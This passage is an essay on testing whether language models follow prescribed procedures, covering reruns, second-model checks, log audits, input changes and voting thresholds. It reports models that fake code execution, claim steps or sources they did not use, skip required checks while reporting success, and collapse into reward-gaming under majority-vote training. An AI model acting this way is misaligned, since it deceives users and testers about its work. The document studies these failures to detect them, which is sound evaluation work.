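Hägele and colleagues compared easier and harder tasks and found that variance made up a larger share of the error on tasks that needed longer reasoning. That can be consistent with errors repeating so often, because Tan and colleagues compared smaller and larger models on the same questions.

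Suppose a small model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, with 30 errors that vary between runs and 10 that repeat. A larger model eliminates 20 of the varying errors, so half of its remaining 20 errors repeat. On 100 harder questions, the larger model makes 35 errors that vary and 12 that repeat. The share of errors that repeat has fallen to about a quarter, but their number has risen from 10 to 12.

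Whether an error repeats across runs also depends on the task. A factual question may rely on a single association that the model learned wrong, while a long calculation can go wrong at many steps. A long procedure can contain both kinds of error, so its final answers may vary between runs even though one step is wrong in the same way every time.

Work on majority voting shows a similar pattern. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes difficult questions as ones where correct runs are rare and the wrong answers differ from each other. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. Both can be true because the most common answer doesn't need many votes. Reruns fail to reveal the problem only when the wrong answer also dominates. If 32 runs give one wrong answer six times, the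 right answer four times and 22 other answers once each, the vote is wrong, but the 19% agreement rate is a clear warning.

### Asking a second model

Errors that one model repeats are often specific to that model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. On the others, Llama was right, gave a different wrong answer or varied between runs. Sampling both models a few times would therefore have revealed disagreement on most of these questions, but not which model was wrong. The figure comes from a single pair of models, and models that share training data or a developer may have more errors in common.

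The second model can also help by reading the first model's answer. Tan and colleagues gave it the question and the answer, trained a probe on its internal state, and combined that probe's output with the output of a probe on the first model. With Llama 3.1 70B as the second model, this raised the AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors from 0.83 to 0.88. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B raised it to 0.85. The method requires access to both models' internal states, so most users of commercial models can only compare answers.

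A second model is less useful for detecting shortcuts. In the opening task, S7 equals the first input. Any model can use this shortcut, so two models that both return 8 may both have skipped the steps.

### Right answers by the wrong method

Checking the answer can't expose a shortcut that gives the right answer, whether the tester uses reruns, a second model or an answer key. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, tried to measure how often this happens in mathematics and science. They count a correct solution as a "hack" if it replaces the essential step of the problem with a search, a guess or an unsupported formula, but not if it uses a different valid method.

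One problem is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the number's sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby numbers for primality and multiplied candidate sets until one matched. Ren and colleagues count the solution as a hack because the problem was meant to test a number-theoretic derivation.

That example also shows how much the label depends on what the user wanted. Every whole number has only one prime factorization, so finding six primes with the right product proves that the answer is correct. A user who only needed the primes would therefore have no reason to object, unlike one who had prescribed a derivation.

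An automatic judge found hacks in 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% of solutions to Olympiad problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. Among answers that would normally count as correct, the share with hacks ranged from 8.2% to 44.1% depending on the model, and was 21% for GPT-5.5.

To validate the judge, experts with PhDs labeled 300 solutions, one expert per solution. The judge agreed with them 75% of the time and found 61% of the hacks they had identified. Ren and colleagues therefore call their rates lower bounds, but the published figures imply that the experts considered about a third of the solutions the judge flagged to be clean. The judge flagged 32% of solutions and the experts 35%, so its misses and false alarms nearly canceled out on this sample, though they may not do so elsewhere.

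Telling the model not to use shortcuts prevented most of them but also reduced the number of legitimate solutions. On a set of hard mathematics problems, an instruction that discouraged hacks and allowed the model to decline to answer reduced accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%. Correct answers that the judge considered hacks fell from 9.4% of all problems to 2.1%, while correct answers without hacks fell from 41.2% to 35.2%.

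This audit comes closer than most studies to testing which method a model used, but the original problems didn't prescribe one. The judge compared each solution with what the problem was supposed to test, not with written steps.

Comparing the reasoning across runs doesn't settle whether the model followed the procedure either. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained small Llama and Qwen models on eight mathematics problems. The Llama model's solutions varied more in meaning, but its working supported its correct answers less often, according to a judging model. Varied working therefore didn't show that the model had used it to reach the answer.

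### Inputs that separate the methods

A better test uses an input for which the procedure and the shortcut give different answers. In the opening task, changing the first step from S1 + S2 to S1 + S1 makes the five results 16, 9, 2, 2 and 9. A model that follows the steps now returns 9, while one that repeats the first input still returns 8.

Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, used the same idea in atmospheric science. They changed one condition in a textbook problem so that the usual method no longer applied, and calculated in advance the number that method would give. A model that returned exactly this number had almost certainly used the usual method. On altered versions of problems that a model could solve in their original form, the failure rate ranged from 3% for the strongest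 of nine model configurations to 36% for the weakest.

In the clearest case, seven of the nine configurations returned the predicted wrong number, so a second model would usually have confirmed the error. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, found little overlap between models' errors on factual questions. Models seem more likely to share an error when a standard method leads to it than when it comes from a gap in one model's knowledge.

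### Memory in place of the supplied text

Some procedures require a model to answer from documents in the prompt. A model that already remembers an answer can give that instead, and reruns will agree. If the remembered answer matches the document, it will also be correct.

*Anchored Confabulation* (Lathkar, 2026) suggests that incomplete evidence can make this worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 160 questions, each requiring three linked facts, using retrieved passages and a prompt that supplied zero, one, two or three of those facts. Lathkar scored how confident the wording of each answer sounded, then measured how well high confidence predicted that a better retrieval system would have done better. The AUROC for this prediction rose from 0.61 with no facts to 0.66 with one, then fell to 0.60 with two and 0.54 with three.

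Lathkar proposes that one confirmed fact makes the model more confident in filling in the rest from memory. The effect is small, and the experiment didn't measure where the answers came from. Answers were also slightly more consistent across runs when the model had one fact, but this could be chance.

Changing the document gives a more direct test. If the refund policy for shoes normally allows 90%, the tester can give the agent a version that allows 83%. An agent that reads the policy refunds €66.40 on an €80 pair, while one that relies on memory or habit refunds €72. Rerunning the task with the original policy can't distinguish the two agents, because both would refund €72.

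### Correct outcomes with skipped steps

An agent can also use the right general method but skip a step that doesn't affect the final result. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) looked for such omissions in simulated customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and, in a separate call, to check each log against them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, got a perfect outcome score in 58 runs but broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them.

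Most of the violations were minor. Across Claude's 140 runs, 449 of the 723 violations were writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade. More seriously, in 11 cases the agent did arithmetic in its reply instead of calling the required calculator. One of these sums, $248 + $259 = $507, was correct, so a check of the outcome would not have detected the violation. Another model, o4-mini, skipped a required identity check seven times.

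AgentPex also writes its own plan for each task and counts departures from that plan as violations. In one conversation, it recorded a violation because the agent didn't look up two flight bookings again after canceling them. Looking them up again is sensible, but the requirement came from AgentPex's plan, so the agent may never have received it as an instruction. A strict test of compliance should count only violations of rules the agent could see.

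How often an agent skips a step affects whether reruns reveal it. Claude broke the rule about messages in 128 of 140 runs, or 91%. Those runs covered many different tasks, but if the rate were similar on a single task, five reruns would all break the rule 64% of the time, and comparing their trajectories would not reveal the violation. The seven missed identity checks were much rarer, so reruns would be more likely to include some runs with the check and some without it.

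In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each do the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench four times. GPT-5 then judged every run on six points, including whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately and took the actions it claimed to have taken. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs failed on at least one point. Cao and colleagues call these runs "corrupt successes".

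GPT-5 reached the right outcome in all four runs on 58% of the retail tasks. When a run also had to pass the six checks, no model succeeded in all four runs on more than 24% of the tasks in either domain. On at least a third of the retail tasks, then, GPT-5 broke a rule in at least one run even though all four runs reached the right outcome, so a tester who compared only outcomes would have seen full agreement and missed the violation.

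These numbers include wrong statements to customers as well as skipped steps, and GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as the others. A manual review of 131 cases also found faults in the benchmark, such as task definitions that left out legitimate ways to complete the task.

For this kind of failure, the log is much better evidence than the answer. A tester can check the order of the calls and compare what the agent claimed with what it did. If the agent writes "I have checked your identity" and the log shows no identity check before that message, one run is enough to establish the failure. Checking a log cost Sharma and colleagues about two cents and took a little over two minutes.

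### Calculations that never ran

Sometimes a model describes a calculation that didn't take place. Ran and colleagues required models to write a program for each of 436 problems and had separate software run it, so they could compare what the models claimed with what was actually run. They found ten responses in which a model had made up the execution of code. Eight came from two versions of ClimateGPT, an older specialized model, and two from Qwen-3.6-27B.

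The ten responses came from eight pairs of model and problem. In two of the pairs, the model invented the same execution in two independent runs, so a rerun would have seemed to confirm the result. The researchers found no complete inventions by frontier models, but they searched only for suspicious wording and may have missed some.

Frontier models misreported which method they had used. One problem is about how pollution spreads on an overcast night and explicitly requires coefficients published by Turner. GPT-5.5 used a different set, by Briggs, but reported using Turner's. Reading the model's explanation wouldn't reveal this, because only the numbers in the program show which set it used. Across 16 configurations with three runs each, only two of the 48 attempts gave the correct result.

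Actually running a program doesn't prove that it does the task, either. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, Adikari and Herath (2026) gave three inexpensive models 992 problems from Project Euler, a public collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The models had to write a Java method for each problem and submit their first attempt without testing it. They were told not to insert known answers.

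In one configuration, GPT-5.4 mini wrote 792 methods that never used the text of the problem. Each multiplied the problem's number by 97, added 13 and scrambled the result in a short loop. Each returned a plausible whole number in under a tenth of a second and would return the same number if called again, but none of the 792 answers was correct.

In the same configuration, the model wrote genuine code for 128 problems and got 116 of them right. All of these were among the first 200 problems, so a tester who checked only the beginning of the collection would have formed a very favorable impression. Across all eight configurations, 38.4% of the methods didn't compute the value they returned. Some contained a fixed number. For the first 100 problems, these numbers matched the published answer 44% of the time, but from problem 401 onward they almost never did. The models had probably memorized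 the early answers, which are widely discussed online.

Reruns help here only if the model writes the program again. It might then choose a different formula and return a different answer, but Adikari and Herath generated each program once, so they didn't test this. The existing programs could already be distinguished from genuine attempts because they ran about a thousand times faster and were wrong every time. A tester without the right answers could give the same puzzle a different number and have the model write a new program. If the answer changes, the program isn't solving the puzzle.

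### Training that rewards agreement

All the failures so far can occur without anyone encouraging them. Some training methods reward agreement directly, because it is available when correct answers aren't. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the following loop:

1. The model answers each of 16 questions 32 times.
2. A program finds the most common answer to each question.
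3. Every run that gave this answer gets a reward of 1, and every other run gets 0.
4. An update to the model makes the rewarded outputs more likely, and the loop starts again with new questions.

This often works at first, because the most common answer is usually a better guess than a single answer. On two of three sets of mathematics problems, the method improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B about as much as training with the correct answers did. On the third set, accuracy on separate test problems peaked after 400 to 600 updates, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

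The loop can also reinforce a wrong answer to a single question. Suppose that in 32 runs of the opening task, 13 stop after the first step and answer 15, while 11 correctly answer 8 and the other eight give various other answers. Training rewards the 13 runs that answered 15 but not the 11 correct ones, so 15 becomes more common in the next round. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states as a proposition that, with continued training, the probability of the model's initially most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is right.

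Taking more samples per question doesn't fix this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyze questions with two possible answers. If each run is right with probability ρ, the chance that a vote of m runs misses the model's own more likely answer is at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

When ρ is 0.4, the wrong answer is more likely than the right one. The formula implies that a vote across 64 runs is wrong at least 72% of the time, and a vote across 256 runs is wrong more than 99% of the time.

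Other researchers have seen the same collapse. Rahman and colleagues found that majority-vote rewards helped only models with extra mathematical training. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first, but collapsed after 500 updates as it converged on a single output. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted how many different final answers models gave in each batch of questions. The number fell along with accuracy, until the models gave the same answer to every question in a batch.

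There are partial remedies. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early, when accuracy on a small set of questions with known answers starts to drop. Ye and colleagues exclude the final answer from the update, so that training changes only the reasoning before it and can't directly make a popular answer more likely. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way averaged 43.3% over nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for majority voting at its best point and 43.9% for training with correct answers.

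### When agreement becomes the target

These collapses are an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. A model can make its runs agree by following the procedure, but if it is rewarded for agreement, always giving the same answer is an easier way to earn the reward.

A tester should account for this when interpreting matching answers. In the earlier five-run example, five equal answers raised the probability of a shortcut from 10% to 14%. If training had already raised the starting probability to 40% at the expense of faithful execution, five equal answers would raise it to 54%, making a shortcut more likely than faithful execution.

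This can happen without retraining the model. A developer who keeps editing a prompt until ten runs agree, or who picks from several models the one whose runs agree most often, is also selecting for agreement. In the opening task, a prompt that gives more prominence to the sample answer might produce 42 every time and be chosen for that reason. Setting the temperature to 0 has a similar effect.

A tester can detect a model that has learned to repeat itself by changing the input, but not by rerunning the same one. If the model gives the same answer to every question, two questions with different correct answers are enough to reveal it. If it has only become more likely to settle on a familiar answer, the tester needs tasks where a log or a known set of intermediate values shows whether the model took each step. Those tasks must not have been used to train the model or choose the prompt.

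## Choosing the number of runs, the threshold and the follow-up check

The number of runs a tester needs depends on how rare a departure they want to catch. If a model departs from the procedure in a share m of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs contains a departure is

1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

For a 95% chance, k must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − m).

| Share of runs that depart | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
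|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

This assumes that the tester can recognize a departure, for instance from a log. Someone who only compares runs with each other must see both a run that departs and one that doesn't, and the chance of that is 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ − mᵏ. A departure that occurs in 90% of runs therefore takes 29 runs to notice, as many as one that occurs in 10%.

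The formula also shows that a few clean runs prove little. If k runs contain no departure, the tester can be 95% confident only that m is below 1 − 0.05^(1/k), which is 45% for five runs, 26% for ten and just under 10% for thirty.

Estimating the agreement rate precisely takes even more runs. Mehta bounds the distance between the observed and true rates at √(ln 40 / 2k) for k runs, with 95% confidence. With three runs the bound is 0.78, which is useless. It falls to 0.43 with ten runs and 0.30 with twenty, and reaching 0.10 would take 185. The bound covers the worst case and the error is usually smaller, but ten runs still aren't enough to reliably distinguish a task with 60% agreement from one with 70%.

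Five to ten runs per task are reasonable for screening many tasks. A single procedure that a company will use thousands of times warrants thirty or more.

### Stopping early

A tester who plans to check every task with any disagreement can stop at the first differing answer. Testing the guesser from the earlier five-run example would then take an average of 2.4 runs instead of five. Testing a model that follows a ten-step procedure would take 4.6, because all five runs usually agree. In the earlier mix of 70% faithful execution, 20% guessing and 10% shortcuts, the average is 4.2, so stopping early saves only about a sixth of the runs.

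Stopping early also hides how the results are spread, which helps to tell slips from guesses. When runs take little compute, finishing all five is better.

Most research on adaptive sampling has the opposite aim of stopping once the runs agree enough for a majority vote to be reliable. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule called adaptive consistency, which compares the counts of the two most common answers and estimates the probability that the leading answer would keep its majority if sampling continued forever. After three runs that all give the same answer, that probability is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. After four it is 97%, so a tester who wants 95% can stop there. One different answer raises the minimum to seven runs.

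Across five models and five sets of mostly mathematical questions, this rule used an average of 7.2 runs per question and was as accurate as a vote over 40 runs, at 84.6%. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a simpler rule, which stops when all the answers in the most recent window are the same. The simpler rule used 9.1 runs. It is risky for checking procedures, because five identical answers in a row would end the sampling even if the four before them had all been different.

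Other methods use more information than the counts. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) also considers the model's confidence in each answer. This cut the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7, with accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of ordinary voting. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* takes more samples for harder questions, and its estimate of semantic entropy predicts errors as well as the standard one with 59% of the samples.

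A tester who checks the results after every run and stops when they seem convincing will be wrong more often than the stated confidence suggests, because each check is another chance to be misled. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) reviews tests that remain valid however often the tester checks. One certifies that the model gives an answer more than half the time, and another that the answer is the model's most common one.

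None of these rules can guarantee that the answer is right, as Saparkhan and colleagues state. They call an answer "safe" if it is correct or if a full set of 40 runs would also have been wrong. A shortcut that gives the same wrong number every time therefore counts as safe.

### Setting a threshold

The tester also has to decide how much disagreement between runs is too much. The best guide is how much the same model's runs disagree on similar tasks where the tester has confirmed, for example from a log, that the model followed the procedure.

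Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, give a formula for this. They used it to detect wrong answers, but it works the same way for skipped steps. Each task gets a disagreement score, such as the share of runs that differ from the most common answer. For a new task with score t,

p = (1 + number of known-good tasks that score t or more) / (1 + number of known-good tasks)

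Suppose a tester has 99 known-good tasks and a new task scores 0.4. If three of the known-good tasks score 0.4 or more, p is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04. A tester who flags every task with p of 0.05 or less will, on average, flag at most 5% of the tasks that the model executes properly. With n known-good tasks, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a 5% cutoff requires at least 19 known-good tasks and a 1% cutoff requires at least 99.

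Using several scores, such as the agreement rate, the semantic entropy and the similarity of the tool calls, raises the chance of a false alarm. Li and colleagues therefore use stricter cutoffs. With three scores and a 5% limit, they flag a task if its lowest p-value is below about 0.9%, its two lowest are both below 1.8%, or all three are below 2.7%. Their actual cutoffs are slightly lower, to allow for chance in the choice of known-good tasks.

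The tester should choose the known-good tasks by checking in the log that the model did every step, regardless of its answers. Li and colleagues counted a question as good if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers resembled the reference answer. For a procedure, that rule would leave out tasks on which the model did every step but often made mistakes, and the resulting threshold would flag too many faithful runs.

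The formula limits only false alarms. It doesn't show how many guesses the threshold misses.

### Why a threshold doesn't transfer

Suppose a tester flags any task on which fewer than eight of ten runs agree. The table uses the slip rates from earlier to show how often this rule would flag a model that follows the procedure every time.

| Model and procedure | Faithful tasks flagged |
|---|---|
| Slip rate 0.5%, 10 steps | 1% |
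| Slip rate 0.5%, 40 steps | 27% |
| Slip rate 0.5%, 200 steps | 99% |
| GPT-5 (one slip in 10,000 steps), 200 steps | less than 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (one slip in 540 steps), 200 steps | 64% |

A rule that works well for ten steps is useless for 200, and a rule that suits GPT-5 would produce a very large number of false alarms when used to test Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Mehta's agents show the same problem in real data, though with correctness as the label. The cutoff for final-answer entropy that best separated right from wrong was 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 1.5 for GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B. Even at these cutoffs, the majority answer was wrong on only 24% of the questions flagged for Claude, 36% for GPT-5 and 45% for Llama. Runs also differed more in their sequence of actions on questions where the agent took more steps, with rank correlations between 0.50 and 0.74.

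*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reports a single-run score that they say needs no new threshold for each model or task. They measure how uncertain the model was at each token, then look up where the average and the maximum fall in a reference distribution from outputs without hallucinations. The cutoff can stay the same because it is a position in that distribution, but building the distribution still requires such outputs. The p-value can also keep one cutoff, because 0.05 means the same thing for every model as long as each model has its own set of known-good tasks.

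Calibration may matter less if the tester only wants to rank tasks. Mehta compared unanimous agreement with a threshold fitted on 70% of the questions and found about the same accuracy when both methods answered the same share of questions. But without known-good tasks, the tester doesn't know how many flags are false alarms.

### A thousand tasks

Suppose a tester gives the model from the earlier Bayes calculation 1,000 ten-step tasks and runs each one five times. The numbers below are rounded.

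| Result of five runs | Follows the procedure | Guesses | Shortcut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 542 | 3 | 90 | 635 |
| Four agree, one differs | 143 | 22 | 9 | 174 |
| No answer appears more than three times | 16 | 175 | 0 | 191 |

If the tester flags every disagreement, 365 tasks need a closer look. Of these, about 197 are guesses, 158 are faithful runs with slips and 10 are shortcuts. The tester should start with the 191 tasks on which the answers scattered. For many purposes, the tester can accept the majority answer on the 174 tasks with one odd answer.

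The other 635 tasks pass, but the model took a shortcut on 90 of them. The tester can't identify those 90 from the answers alone, and so can estimate their number only by auditing a random sample of the 635.

An audit of 50 tasks would find about seven shortcuts, and the chance of finding none is less than one in 2,000. Seven out of 50 is 14%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 27%, or between 37 and 170 of the 635 tasks. If the audit found none, the tester could be 95% confident that the true share was below 6%.

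The sample has to be random. Someone who picks the tasks that look suspicious may find more shortcuts but can't estimate how many remain. The audit also needs a method that can detect a shortcut, such as reading the log or changing the input.

An audit of this size only measures the problem, since about 83 of the 90 shortcuts would still be among the tasks that passed. If that is too many, the tester has to either run a follow-up check on the whole group or look for a feature that the seven tasks the audit caught have in common, such as a sample answer in the prompt, and check every task with that feature.

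### When reruns are cheap

According to Mehta, three runs of a HotpotQA question cost $0.03 to $0.15, depending on the model. As an example, we can assume that each run costs $0.05 and that a person needs ten minutes to redo a task, at a cost of $5, or four minutes to read one full log, at a cost of $2. The labor costs are made up.

| Method, for 1,000 tasks | Cost |
|---|---|
| A person redoes every task | $5,000 |
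| Four extra runs per task, then a person redoes the 365 flagged tasks and 50 others | $2,275 |
| A person reads one log per task | $2,000 |

Reruns save more than half the cost of a full manual check. Reading one log per task is slightly cheaper still and also catches a step that the agent always skips, but it covers only one run. If the agent leaves out a step in 30% of runs, there is a 30% chance that a single log shows the omission and an 83% chance that five runs differ from one another. Having a model check the logs would be much cheaper than either method, at the two cents per log from the customer-service experiments, but such checkers also make mistakes.

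Reruns are therefore most useful when there is no informative log, as with a model that returns only a number. They save money if the extra runs cost less than the manual checks they avoid. In this example they avoid 635 checks, worth $3,175. Without the audits, the saving would disappear at about $0.80 per run.

Long agent tasks can easily take more than that. In Mehta's software-repair experiment, GPT-5 averaged 10.5 steps per attempt, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged 81.8. At that rate, five Gemini runs on one bug take about 400 steps, and a person might read one log in less time than Gemini takes to produce the other four.

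Actions with side effects make rerunning a task even harder. For example, rerunning a shop's refund task five times would refund the customer five times. To avoid this, the tester can run the task in a copy of the shop's systems, or stop each rerun just before the first irreversible action and compare the actions the agent was about to take across runs. If neither is practical, it is better to read the log of the one real run.

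### Asking for intermediate values

The simplest follow-up is to have the model state the result of every step before its final answer, and to recompute each result with ordinary software. The tester should check each step against both the model's own earlier values and the correct ones.

In the opening task, suppose a run gives 16, 9, 2, 2 and 9 instead of 15, 8, 1, 1 and 8. All five values are wrong, but the last four follow correctly from the first, because 16 − 7 is 9, 9 − 7 is 2, and 7 + 2 is 9. The model seems to have followed the procedure and made one mistake. If a run gives 15, 3, 12, 1 and 42, hardly any value follows from the ones before it, so a guess is much more likely.

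This check is cheap and locates the error, but a run that passes may still need one of the checks below.

### Changing the input or the wording

In *metamorphic testing*, software testers check how a program's outputs relate to each other instead of comparing each with a known answer. In the two basic versions, the tester either changes the input so that the answer must change, or changes the wording so that the answer must stay the same.

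The first version is the best way to catch a shortcut, as the earlier example with a changed first step showed. But raising x from 8 to 9 in the opening task wouldn't catch a model that just returns x, because the right answer also becomes 9.

The tester doesn't always need to know the new answer, because sometimes the direction of the change is enough. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that applies this to database queries written by a model. If someone asks for all customers and then for all customers in Spain, the first list must include everyone on the second. If it doesn't, at least one of the model's queries is wrong. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested a similar way to find faulty queries without an answer key. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of faults found,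 was between 0.69 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

*MetaRAG* (Sok, Luz and Haddam, 2025) applies both versions to answers that a model bases on retrieved documents. It replaces words in a claim with synonyms, after which the documents should still support the claim, and with antonyms, after which they should contradict it. A claim that fails either test probably didn't come from the documents.

Rewording is better at catching stable guesses. According to the survey, DrHall, a 2025 tool, has six basic ways of changing how a model approaches a question and three combinations of them. It may ask the model to reason step by step, put the question in several languages or supply outside information. A made-up answer tends to change when this is done, while a well-founded one should stay the same. Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) rely on the same hypothesis in *Hallucination Detection in Large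 Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*.

For a written procedure, the tester might rename the variables, translate the steps or move the sample answer. But a model that copies the sample answer could well keep copying it, and one that returns x will return x in any language. A stable answer after rewording is therefore much weaker evidence than a correct change after a new input. The tester must also check that the new wording means exactly the same as the old, or even runs that follow the procedure will differ.

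All these tools look for wrong facts or faulty queries. None of their scores shows how well they would detect a skipped step.

### Cutting the reasoning short

If a model works through 40 steps to reach an answer, it shouldn't have that answer after three. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by interrupting the model after each step of its reasoning, making it answer immediately, and measuring how concentrated its probabilities are on particular answers. The probabilities tend to be concentrated from the start when the model takes a shortcut, and become concentrated gradually when it reasons its way to the answer.

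Their experiments come closer than most to testing which method a model used. The researchers gave small models difficult math and code questions, and in one setting added a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a particular value. They counted a response as a shortcut if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it. In two other settings, they trained models in flawed environments, such as one where the grader accepted any number divisible by 5.

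The AUROC for telling shortcuts from genuine reasoning was 0.78 to 0.95 on math and 0.64 to 0.77 on code. On math, the interruption method had an F1 of 0.73 to 0.95, compared with 0.59 to 0.66 for GPT-4o when it only read the written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues chose the cutoff for those F1 scores on a separate set of labeled examples, so this check needs calibration too.

Their method requires token probabilities. A tester without them can interrupt the run, sample several answers and see whether most already match the final one. A version that samples eight answers at each point did about as well on math but took more than ten times as long. Either way, the tester must be able to feed partial reasoning back to the model, which many commercial services don't allow.

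An early answer is common even when nothing suspicious is happening. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted Qwen3-4B after every sentence and found that its answer changed on only 32% of questions. Its choice of which tool to use almost never changed. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five reasoning models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning after first reaching their final answer.

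Other experiments had the opposite result. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), the right answer was available after the first step in fewer than 5% of the trials that ended correctly. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), nearly all the models became more likely to give their final answer as they saw more of their own reasoning.

The difficulty of the task probably explains much of this. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that two models settled on an answer early for MMLU's general-knowledge questions but needed their reasoning for GPQA's harder science questions. A model may be able to do the opening task's five additions and subtractions without writing anything, so an early answer of 8 means little. An early answer to a 40-step calculation is much more suspicious. The tester should interrupt some known-good runs at the same points to see whether the suspect run settled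 unusually early.

### Having the model run code

A model can also do the task a second time by writing a program that other software runs. Saparkhan and colleagues alternated between written reasoning and programs, and stopped once an answer from one matched an answer from the other. Two attempts were enough for 78.6% of questions, and the average was 4.3. Accuracy was 85.4%, slightly better than a vote over 40 written solutions.

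This works because the two approaches tend to make different mistakes. Written reasoning contains arithmetic errors, such as 53 − 35 = 8, while programs may use the wrong operation, such as dividing instead of taking a remainder. Stopping when the first two written solutions matched gave clearly lower accuracy.

When both were wrong in the same way, the model had usually misunderstood the question. It sometimes treated a yearly raise as a one-time raise, or counted the year a company broke even as its first profitable year. Running code doesn't fix a misreading, and 40 written solutions would mostly have been wrong on these questions too.

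For a procedure, the program is also useful as a record of the method. The tester can read it, check that it has one line for each step and run it on new inputs with almost no effort. If the answers from the written runs vary but the program follows the steps and gives a consistent answer, arithmetic errors probably caused the variation. If the program only prints a number, the model didn't carry out the procedure there either.

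### A million steps without an error

Reruns can also prevent errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used them to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move would have spoiled the result.

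Under the prompt's fixed method, the model had to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved that disk, and otherwise make the only legal move that didn't involve it. Each step has only one right output under this method, so checking correctness is very close to checking whether the model followed the procedure.

Each move was a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without long reasoning. The call contained the rules, the previous move and the current position, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system sampled answers to each step until one was three votes ahead of every other.

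If the model gets a step right with probability p, and all its errors are the same wrong answer, a rule that requires a lead of k votes picks the wrong answer with probability

(1 − p)ᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If the model errs once in 1,000 calls, it has practically no chance of completing a million steps with one call per step. Accepting an answer only once it leads by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

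Meyerson and colleagues discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and sampled again, instead of repairing it. Responses beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Such responses were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Discarding is sensible when the goal is a correct result, but a tester who wants to know how often the model departs from a procedure should count the discarded outputs too.

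The vote works only if errors on the same step are mostly independent. In a preliminary test with 10,000 random steps, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same step wrong in both of two separate runs. But in the full run, one step took 18 votes. The position listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. Meyerson and colleagues print two wrong answers, and in both the model read one of the lists from the wrong end and made the same illegal move. The right answer eventually won, but if the misreading had been more common than the correct reading, more votes would have made the wrong answer more likely to win. The researchers suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that the model is less likely to repeat the same error.

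Voting on single steps also helps with long procedures, where comparing final answers no longer works. If an answer had to lead by two votes at every step, the faithful model in the earlier example would get the 200-step procedure right about 99.5% of the time instead of 37%. A step with scattered votes would then stand out, because a faithful model almost never makes two mistakes on the same step. The tester must be able to divide the procedure into small steps and pass the full state from each to the next, which is easy for the Towers of Hanoi but not for grading an essay.

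### The protocol

1. Write the procedure so that each step has one reasonable reading, and mark which parts of the output it fixes.
2. Collect tasks on which a log or another direct check shows that the model followed the procedure.
3. Run each of these tasks five to ten times from a fresh start, at temperature 1 or the deployed setting, and set the threshold from the results. Repeat this for every new model or task length.
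4. Run the new tasks the same number of times. Use about 30 runs if a departure in one run out of ten would matter.
5. Compare the fixed parts of the output, and the logs if there are any.
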